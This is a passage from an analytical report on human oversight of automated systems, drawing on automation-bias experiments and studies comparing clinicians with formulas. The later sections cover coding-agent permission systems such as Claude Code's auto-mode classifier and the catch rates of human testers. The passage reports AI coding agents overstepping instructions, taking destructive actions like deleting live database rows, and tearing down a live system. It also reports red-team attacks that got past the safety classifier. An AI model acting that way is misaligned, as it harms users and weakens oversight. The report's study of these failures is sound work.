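1. Search: look at the cues in order of validity. Neither city is the capital, so go on to football.
2. Stop: end the search at the first cue on which the cities differ. Only Aldorf has a team.
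3. Decide: choose the city with the "yes". The answer is Aldorf.

The university and the airport do not affect the choice. Someone who counted the "yes" answers would choose Belstadt by two to one. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, would estimate a weight for each cue and add up the weighted cues. The weights have to account for overlap between cues, since cities with airports tend to have universities too. Estimates of that overlap from a small number of cities are unstable and add variance.

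In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the methods on 20 sets of data from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, testing each method on cases it had not learned from. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average and regression 7.7. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best predicted the new ones more accurately on average. One task was to predict which of two schools had the higher drop-out rate. According to the original study's figures, as cited by Collins in *Gerd Gigerenzer’s Gut Feelings*, regression was right 72% of the time on known cases and 54% on new ones, while take-the-best fell only from 65% to 60%. Even take-the-best was therefore only modestly better on new cases than a coin toss, which would score 50%.

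The simple rule is not always more accurate. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed an environment in which take-the-best had no bias, and it was still less accurate than a variant that took account of the overlap between cues. These studies compared take-the-best with regression, decision trees and small neural networks that learned from few examples. Today's AI systems learn from vastly more data, so the results are little evidence of whether a simple rule would outperform them.

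### The flu forecast

A later contest did involve big data. Google Flu Trends used people's Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu. Its engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries, then increased the number to about 160 after the model missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak. In February 2013, the journal *Nature* reported that the model's estimates were more than double the official figure (Lazer et al., 2014, *The Parable of Google Flu*). Google shut Flu Trends down in 2015.

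Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with the simple rule that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's. Between March 2007 and August 2015, the rule was wrong by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. These errors are based on the final official figures, which forecasters did not have at the time. With the figures as first published, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

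However, a regression on the same data point did as well as the rule, and slightly better (0.24) with the figures as first published. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argues that the rule succeeded because it adapts quickly, and that its simplicity was incidental. If flu suddenly becomes more common, the rule is wrong for one week and then catches up, while a model built around an old average keeps making the same error. Forecasters can also design complex models that adapt. The rule fails when an epidemic grows exponentially. If cases double every week, its forecast is always half the true number.

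In both contests, a computer worked out the validity of every cue, kept the cues in the right order and applied the rule without lapses. Its success does not show that a person would choose a suitable rule or apply it consistently, and an employer could just as well use the result as a reason to replace the person with the rule. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* points out that research comparing people directly with algorithms has been "relatively one-sided", in favour of algorithms.

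Gigerenzer and Brighton cite evidence that experienced handball players made better decisions when they had less time, and that expert golfers, but not novices, putted better when limited to three seconds. These experts had practised for years and saw the result of every attempt immediately, and few overseers have had practice like that in their work.

### Clinicians against formulas

The strongest evidence against expert judgement comes from comparisons with statistical formulas. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple formulas. The studies covered outcomes such as academic success and violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case.

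Later research confirmed that formulas are rarely less accurate than human judgement. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies, most from medicine and clinical psychology. The formula was more accurate in 63 studies and the clinician in 8 (6%), with no real difference in the other 65. Clinicians therefore did at least as well as the formula in just over half of the studies, but when the two are equally accurate, the formula is usually cheaper and faster.

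Inconsistency explains much of the gap. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians the personality-test profiles of patients and asked them to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. From each clinician's answers he estimated how much weight that clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. He used these weights as a statistical copy of the clinician and compared the two on new cases. The copies were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. A copy's weights reflect the clinician's mistaken beliefs, but they stay the same from case to case. They also leave out any special insight into individual patients, so the copies would have done worse if the clinicians' departures from their usual weights had mostly reflected such insight.

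Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, accept these results but reject the conclusion that people are inept. Most of the tasks had only weak and uncertain cues, and the formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians. None of the studies showed clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used. Formulas do better on such tasks because they detect weak patterns and use them consistently.

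These studies also don't measure oversight, because the clinician and the formula judge each case separately. They don't show how often a clinician reviewing the formula's results would catch its errors or wrongly override correct results, so a clinician who is less accurate than the formula overall might still improve on it.

### The conditions for trusting an expert

Kahneman and Klein agreed on when an expert's intuition deserves trust, although they had expected to disagree when they began writing together. Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure.

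Expert judgement is accurate only when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. A burning building usually shows signs before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. Nobody can reliably forecast political events far in advance, and experts who tried did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Regularities can also mislead. One early twentieth-century doctor correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

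Nurses in neonatal intensive care show what people can learn when the conditions are right. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified cues that were not yet in the medical literature, a few of them the opposite of the signs in adults. Researchers can't tell from such interviews how often the nurses raised false alarms. Klein's field also usually identifies experts by their reputation among colleagues, so someone can qualify as an expert and still be less accurate than a formula.

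Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. Kahneman and Klein also warn that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

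Overseers of AI systems may have this problem. A radiologist can be expert at reading scans but have no skill at telling when a diagnostic tool is wrong, because the two tasks depend on different cues. Feedback also varies by job. A radiologist who sees biopsy results soon learns which kinds of scans are misleading, but a loan officer who rejects an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. An employer can check for both conditions before assigning anyone to oversight.

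Kahneman and Klein agree that people must keep supervising algorithms even where formulas are more accurate, because circumstances change and a formula can become obsolete. They also acknowledge that this supervision is hard to sustain, since people become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, a form of automation bias.

### The broken leg

Meehl, who did much to discredit clinical judgement, also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. That person should abandon the 90% estimate. The formula has no variable for broken legs because too few appeared in the data to estimate their effect, but an observer doesn't need data to know that someone who has just broken a leg is unlikely to go out.

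The broken leg is an example of private information, meaning facts relevant to a case that the overseer has and the system does not. Such a fact can justify an override even where Kahneman and Klein would distrust intuition. The observer only has to know the fact and what follows from it, and doesn't need skill at predicting how professors spend their evenings or feedback on earlier predictions.

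But people can mistake an ordinary detail for a broken leg. If the professor merely looks tired, and tiredness makes no difference to cinema visits, an observer who overrides the formula will be wrong nine times out of ten. The observer may feel as sure about the tiredness as about a broken leg. An overseer can write down a specific fact like a broken leg for a colleague to check, but a colleague can't check a vague sense that this case is different.

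## How well people catch errors made by automated systems

Experiments on oversight have people check a machine's answers, unlike the comparisons of clinicians with formulas. Researchers began running oversight experiments in flight simulations in the 1990s, after airlines had automated much of the cockpit to reduce pilot error. Those experiments and later ones are the main evidence that overseers miss a system's mistakes.

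People may catch few errors in an experiment because of a limit they would have in any job, or because of the task itself. Participants may miss errors because errors are rare, because they have nothing to check the system's answers against, or because nobody tells them afterwards whether they were right. In real workplaces, overseers may also lack the authority to overrule the system, but this explains little of the results below, because participants in almost all of these experiments could reject the system's output whenever they liked.

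### Errors of omission and commission

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 80 students on a simple flight simulation. Each student had to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

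The experiment measured two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to respond to a problem because the aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking other evidence, or despite evidence that contradicts it.

Aviation Today (2000) reported that students with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions. They expected the aid to miss some events, guessing on average that it announced 81% of them, when it announced 94%.

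The abstract of the 1999 paper states that students without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same experiment, also gives the scores for the other events. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
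| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 follows from the totals, since students without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow.)

The aid therefore prevented more mistakes than it caused. On the 12 events where it failed, students responded correctly 5.6 times on average, or 47% of the time. But they also made mistakes on about five of the events it had announced correctly, so they scored hardly better than the 88 they would have scored by always following it. At these rates, the aid would have had to fail on about a fifth of events before it did more harm than good. That assumes that students would not have become more careful with a worse aid, and that every event mattered equally, whereas in a real cockpit one missed engine fire matters more than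 many late button presses.

The students had perfect evidence on the screen, so neither a lack of evidence nor, as a related experiment suggests, inexperience alone explains their errors. In that experiment, airline pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

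A follow-up experiment with 144 students tested several remedies. Neither working in pairs, nor a "Verify" prompt on the screen, nor telling students they must check the aid made a significant difference. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from an average of 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but had no effect on errors of omission. This may be because people can check a wrong instruction but have no reason to look when the aid gives no instruction. Training can therefore reduce one of the two kinds of error, and the 65% figure is not a fixed property of people.

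### How workload and reliability affect attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and explains both kinds of error in terms of attention. Complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated task, arises when people have manual tasks to do at the same time and so look less often at the task the machine does well. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

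In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, volunteers did three flight tasks at once, including supervising an automated engine monitor. When the monitor's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers noticed about a third of its failures. When it alternated between high and low reliability, they noticed about four fifths. Volunteers who had only the monitor to watch did well in both cases.

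People of similar ability thus did well or badly depending on the task, which is strong evidence against a fixed limit on how well people catch errors. But the conditions that produced the poor results are hard to avoid, because employers usually automate a task so that people can do something else at the same time, and developers try to make a system's reliability high and steady.

A visible failure restores attention, though perhaps only briefly. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, an error with no outward sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. These small numbers suggest that a week-old warning would do little to help an overseer. Participants who missed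 a defect were often highly confident, and they stayed confident even after seeing how the previous round had turned out.

### Physicians and a failing heart-sound classifier

In most of these experiments, the system makes occasional mistakes at a steady rate. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied a system that became less accurate over time. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI classifier. They told the participants that the classifier had been 96% accurate in tests, but they had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture on the screen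 also came from a different recording than the sound.

On the first ten recordings, the physicians were right 81% of the time, but they would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted every answer from the classifier. The classifier was wrong on all of the last ten, so the physicians could be right only by rejecting its answers. They caught 58% of these errors, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

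Half of the physicians saw the classifier's answer before giving their own. The other half classified each recording first, then saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Psychologists call this second procedure a cognitive forcing technique, and it is the measure Mitchell and colleagues proposed for people who supervise AI agents.

Overall, the physicians who decided first were about as accurate as the other group. On the last ten recordings, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. With only 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but the trial does not support using it as a safeguard.

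The physicians' first, unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate over the 40 recordings, so the recordings had not become harder. Their final answers got worse because they gave up correct judgements in favour of wrong advice. Their confidence in their own judgement fell even though their skill had not, and it fell faster than their trust in the classifier. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the 96% figure led physicians to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the classifier.

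Other experiments have found that it matters when people see the AI's advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which participants judged criminal cases with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they received it before judging the case themselves.

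These findings are compatible with the heart-sound trial if deciding first solves only part of the problem. It stops the machine from shaping a person's first impression, but when the two answers conflict, someone who trusts the machine more will still choose the machine's. An employer who wants overseers to decide first may therefore also have to give them good reason to trust their own judgement, such as a record of how often they have been right.

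The classifier was wrong on half of the 40 recordings, and the physicians could replay each one as often as they liked, so neither rare errors nor missing evidence can explain the trial's result. But they had no patient to examine and no medical history. They also got no feedback, which makes a decline in the classifier's accuracy hard to see. When accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, physicians who never learn the correct diagnoses can notice only that they disagree with the classifier more often, and may blame either the classifier or themselves. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the classifier had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly.

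Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such declines, because they can track results across many patients. The set-up less easily explains why physicians abandoned correct judgements, although they might have done so less often if they had been given a true accuracy figure.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an algorithm

The heart-sound trial does not show whether the physicians would have deferred just as much to a human colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) made this comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher reviewed one piece of student work that already had a score of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to either a colleague or an algorithm. The score was always wrong. In about half of the cases the student had four of the five answers right and deserved an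 8, and in the rest the student had one right and deserved a 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they could work out the fair grade themselves.

Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' grades were off by about 1.4 points on average if they thought the 5 came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from an algorithm. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

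The 22% increase under the AI label was about 0.3 points. A teacher who left the score unchanged would have been 3 points from the fair grade, and teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague still ended up nearly 1.5 points away. When the score was too generous, the average distance was 1.8 to 1.9 points whatever the label. Most of the error therefore had little to do with AI. The teachers may have been reluctant to change any score already on the page, or some may have disagreed about what the work deserved. Replacing the algorithm with a human first marker would remove only a small part of the error.

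Goulas and colleagues suggest that the extra deference arose because teachers saw the algorithm as a more able grader. Their evidence is weak, because they asked for these opinions only after the teachers had graded, and they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both situations. The label seems to have had a small effect on harsh scores, but the study does not establish why.

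The teachers in this experiment corrected too little even though they had full authority and the evidence they needed was in front of them, so most of the usual excuses do not apply. However, each teacher graded a single invented case in an online survey, in return for a €0.50 donation to charity, and no real student's grade was at stake. Some may have read carelessly, though carelessness alone would not explain why the label mattered.

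### Corrections that miss the worst recommendations

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that people corrected small errors more often than large ones. An overseer who did the reverse might still be useful as an emergency brake. The study asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how well US high-school students had done in a national mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject, and a recommended prediction from a statistical model or another person. 108 participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and the other 184 could adjust it.

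The second group adjusted 63% of the recommendations and made them slightly worse. Its predictions were wrong by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not intervene. Sele and Chugunova then looked at the least accurate quarter of recommendations, which were wrong by at least 26 points. Participants adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others. Their adjustments were also smaller, at 9.6 points compared with 11.3 for the others.

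The participants had almost no way of knowing which recommendations were worst, because they saw the same nine facts that the model used. A model of this kind makes its largest errors on students who do not fit their profile, such as a gifted mathematician whose background and plans suggest an average score. A person reading that profile could not identify the student either. The participants also received no feedback. The experiment shows that people who know no more than a competent model can make its predictions slightly worse by adjusting them, and there is little reason to expect practice alone to change that. It does not show that people fail to notice large errors they could have seen.

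*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists received an AI's predictions and whether they received contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not, on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions and their own information as statistically independent, even though agreement between two assessments of the same scan is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

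The radiologists thus benefited from private information even though they combined it badly with the AI's prediction.

### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. Because the tasks ranged from diagnosing disease to spotting fake reviews, the paper expresses every difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

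People working with AI outperformed people working alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The shortfall came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, as overseers do when they accept or reject an output. On tasks such as writing, the combination outperformed either alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

How well people and AI performed together depended mostly on which was more accurate alone. Together they did better than either alone when people were more accurate (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

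Vaccaro and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people used AI systems that were each 73% accurate. When classifying bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who can barely do the task have to guess and so overrule the AI when it is right.

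The meta-analysis uses a demanding standard, because it compares people and AI working together with whichever does better alone, and an employer may not know in advance which one that is. It also covers systems from before mid-2023, and AI has since become more accurate at many tasks, so more tasks probably now fall into the group in which human involvement reduced accuracy. Explanations and confidence scores from the AI, which developers often add to help overseers, made no significant difference on average.

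Later studies have found that people sometimes trust automated systems too much and sometimes too little. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested how well cardiologists identified a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. The AI identified every severe case that independent experts had confirmed, while the cardiologists, working alone, misdiagnosed 20.6%. Their reports changed little when they had the AI's help, especially among the most experienced.

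In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment made two errors. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy, but they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Laux and Ruschemeier's warning about measures against automation bias applies here, because more scepticism would make the first error worse.

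People can also make a meaningful contribution when they work with AI. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), teams checked whether published social-science research was reproducible. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams in which AI led the work, but no better than teams without AI. Checking research is closer to an overseer's job than labelling photographs is, because it involves searching for errors in someone else's work.

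### Whether feedback would raise the catch rate

Kahneman and Klein held that people become skilled only with practice and clear feedback, and few of the experiments in the meta-analysis provided either. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 74 papers that reported those experiments. The typical study had a single session of 30 trials with no practice round, and participants never learned the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition in which participants learned how each case had turned out.

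With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), but these estimates are too uncertain to establish a difference. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). An explanation can make a wrong answer look convincing, and a person who never sees the outcome can't learn which explanations to distrust.

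Berger and colleagues acknowledge that these are comparisons between different studies. None of the 74 studies tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some participants and not others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Even so, the reanalysis weakens any claim that the pooled result measures how well people can oversee AI, because that result mostly describes beginners who had no chance to improve.

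But feedback does not always teach people to distrust a faulty system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to a fictitious treatment. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and did not work at all in the second. Physicians kept following the AI's classifications despite having information that contradicted them, and in the second experiment they did not realise that the treatment was useless.

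A physician has to compare patients who received a treatment with patients who did not to see that it is useless, which is much harder than reading the correct answer after each case. An employer who wants overseers to learn from experience would have to make such comparisons for them, for example by regularly showing them which of the system's outputs later proved wrong.

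## How evidence of human error has changed products

An employer who learns that overseers miss errors can train the overseers, redesign their task or take it away. According to the second link of the claim, designers who see people mainly as a source of error will take the task away. In documents published in 2026, several makers of coding agents cited human error as a reason for reducing their users' control. A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. A bad command can delete files or send private data to outsiders, so these agents used to ask their users for permission very often.

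### How Claude Code stopped asking

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally had to approve every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (24 March 2026) introduced an alternative in which a second AI model, the classifier, checks risky kinds of action before they run. The classifier blocks actions that look destructive or that would send data where it should not go, and the agent then usually finds another way to do the work.

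The announcement described manual approval as a safe default, but one that kept developers from starting a long task and walking away. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* added that users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and warned that over time they stop paying close attention, which it called approval fatigue.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 actions in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions during real work at the company, and the classifier let 17% of them through. Anthropic considered this a big improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed each action carefully. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it later, so Anthropic could test the classifier on some of them only because a person had caught them first.

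Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode, unless the user had chosen another setting. It compared the classifier with the average user, reporting that users were now approving 97% of prompts and that human testers in an experiment had caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. By 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

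Users can still return to manual approval with a keystroke or name kinds of action that always need their consent, according to Anthropic's documentation. Claude Code also goes back to asking them if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user's default role changed from approving each action ("in the loop") to watching and stepping in ("on the loop"). Experienced users had already moved that way by choice. In an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, experienced users let the agent run without manual approval more often than new users did, but interrupted it on about 9% of work steps, compared with about 5% for new users.

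### The planted command

For the experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic's published totals are enough to fill in the whole table.

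| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. Adding this kind of human check would have made almost no difference, even though the tester and the classifier could in principle have caught different commands.

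Approval fatigue explains only part of the failure. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Because even fresh testers missed most of them, the enforced breaks that Mitchell and colleagues propose would probably not have made this check reliable.

Anthropic gives no false-override rate for the experiment, but its other figures suggest that the classifier does well on this measure too. In the earlier test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary work at the company. By comparison, users reject about 3% of prompts, though some of those rejections are surely justified.

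The experiment left out most of what a developer knows. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and little idea which files mattered. The project's own developer might know that a database with a harmless-sounding name holds live customer records.

The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas many of the classifier's earlier mistakes concerned doubtful cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. A user who asks an agent to tidy up some old work knows whether they meant it to delete the shared copy. That knowledge could make users better at judging such requests than the testers were at judging planted commands, but only if they read the prompt.

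### Approval rates and rejected plans

The 97% approval rate is much weaker evidence than the experiment. If 97 out of every 100 prompts are for harmless commands, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts were probably routine, but still takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer has stopped paying attention. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automated reviewer for actions that go beyond the agent's normal limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that this reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it reviews. Fatigue can't explain that rate, because the reviewer is automated. To find out whether a reviewer is paying attention, someone has to plant a known error, as Anthropic did.

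The same Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, which are written proposals that the agent presents before it edits anything and that the user can approve or ask to change. People evidently read these proposals. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and users know what they want the software to do, so they can tell that a plan would build the wrong thing without knowing much about security.

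But many users presumably rejected safe plans because they preferred another approach, and Anthropic does not report how often anyone spotted a dangerous step. The 39% therefore can't be compared with the testers' 13.6% as a second catch rate. It does show that Claude Code's users don't approve everything the agent proposes. Anthropic had both figures and kept plan approval, whereas a designer who had only the figures for permission prompts might reasonably have concluded that users were no use as reviewers and removed plan approval as well.

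### Why replacing the prompts may have been safer

Users were already removing permission prompts on their own. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were making its engineers more likely to bypass the checks entirely. For these users, the realistic alternative to auto mode's classifier was running commands without any check.

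For many other users, the prompt had become close to nominal oversight. It interrupted their work, recorded their consent and rarely changed what happened next. Green's objection to human oversight policies applies here because, after an accident, a company could have used the click to blame the user.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. This happened in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

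This comparison is less convincing than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged auto-mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the overall rate of serious harm would have been the same in both modes.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked the classifier. After Anthropic made improvements in response, the classifier's miss rate on those attacks and a new set fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo's results don't show how human reviewers would have done on the same attacks.

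Overall, the evidence favours the change for a typical user who faces repeated prompts. Anthropic cited human error as a reason for reducing a human check, which the second link predicts. But outcomes probably improved, whereas the fourth link predicts they would worsen.

Some reviewers are more careful than the average, and a default also applies to people who never think about their settings. An engineer who reads every prompt while working on a live payment system might be worse off in auto mode. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

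### Longer tasks and more code

Anthropic had other reasons for the change besides human error. Auto mode lets the agent work for hours without interruption, and the August article reports that business customers who use it produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Those customers had chosen auto mode, so some may have been more productive anyway. Like Uber in its case for pilotless air taxis, Anthropic describes people as unreliable and also stands to gain commercially from needing less of their time.

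When Anthropic launched auto mode, months before it published the experiment, it said the mode was for long tasks. This suggests that convenience was the original motive. The evidence of human error may have had more influence on the decision to make auto mode the default, since a company would find it hard to justify a default less safe than the old one.

Auto mode also reduces human input more than the evidence justifies. According to Anthropic's documentation, it encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, but an experiment on permission prompts does not show that users answer such questions badly. Asking what the user wants is also one of the few chances the agent has to get information only the user holds before it acts. The desire for faster work explains this feature better than concern about human error does.

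OpenAI gave similar reasons when it released Codex's automated reviewer in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts lead users to switch off the limits, to write rules that allow too much, or to approve commands they do not understand because they are tired or lack expertise. They also mention "large productivity costs". In an illustration based on use inside OpenAI, manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times in 10,000 actions. The automated reviewer rejected seven of the 720, and the agent stopped to ask the user in only three cases.

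An automated reviewer might strengthen the human check that remains, because a person who sees three requests instead of 720 could give each one more attention. Trębacz and colleagues do not report whether people judge those requests any better.

The company behind Cursor, another coding tool, made automated review the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak argue in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, but neither they nor Trębacz and colleagues measure this. Of the three competing companies that adopted much the same design, only Anthropic published a catch rate for human reviewers. A shared belief that people stop reading may have been enough to persuade the other two, which also had the same commercial reason to want fewer interruptions.

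One exception in Claude Code helps to separate these explanations. Organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health data, still start in manual mode. Their engineers presumably tire of prompts as quickly as anyone else's, so Anthropic is unlikely to have made the exception because it trusts them more. Its view of its users did not determine the design by itself. The consequences of a mistake and the rules a customer must follow probably mattered too.

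### Amazon's extra reviews

At Amazon, blaming a person for an outage led to more human checking. In December 2025, an outage hit a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, use to track their spending. The newsletter Last Week in AWS attributes the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding assistant, which tore down and replaced part of a live system. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically access controls that someone had set up wrongly.

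The two accounts are compatible, since an assistant can do this kind of damage only if it has access to the system. An investigator who stopped at either one would miss part of the cause, as in the aviation cases. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had an interest in the second account. Even so, it responded to one person's mistake partly by involving a second person, through mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

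Amazon's response to the next outages is disputed. Its shopping site failed several times in early March 2026. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an internal email from senior vice-president Dave Treadwell, first reported by the *Financial Times*. The email reportedly included a plan to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

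Other reports describe a broader programme. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites internal documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that the programme affects about 335 systems and includes extra approvals, fuller documentation and automated checks. Amazon's denial was about rules for engineers who use AI, so it does not rule out a programme covering every change to those systems.

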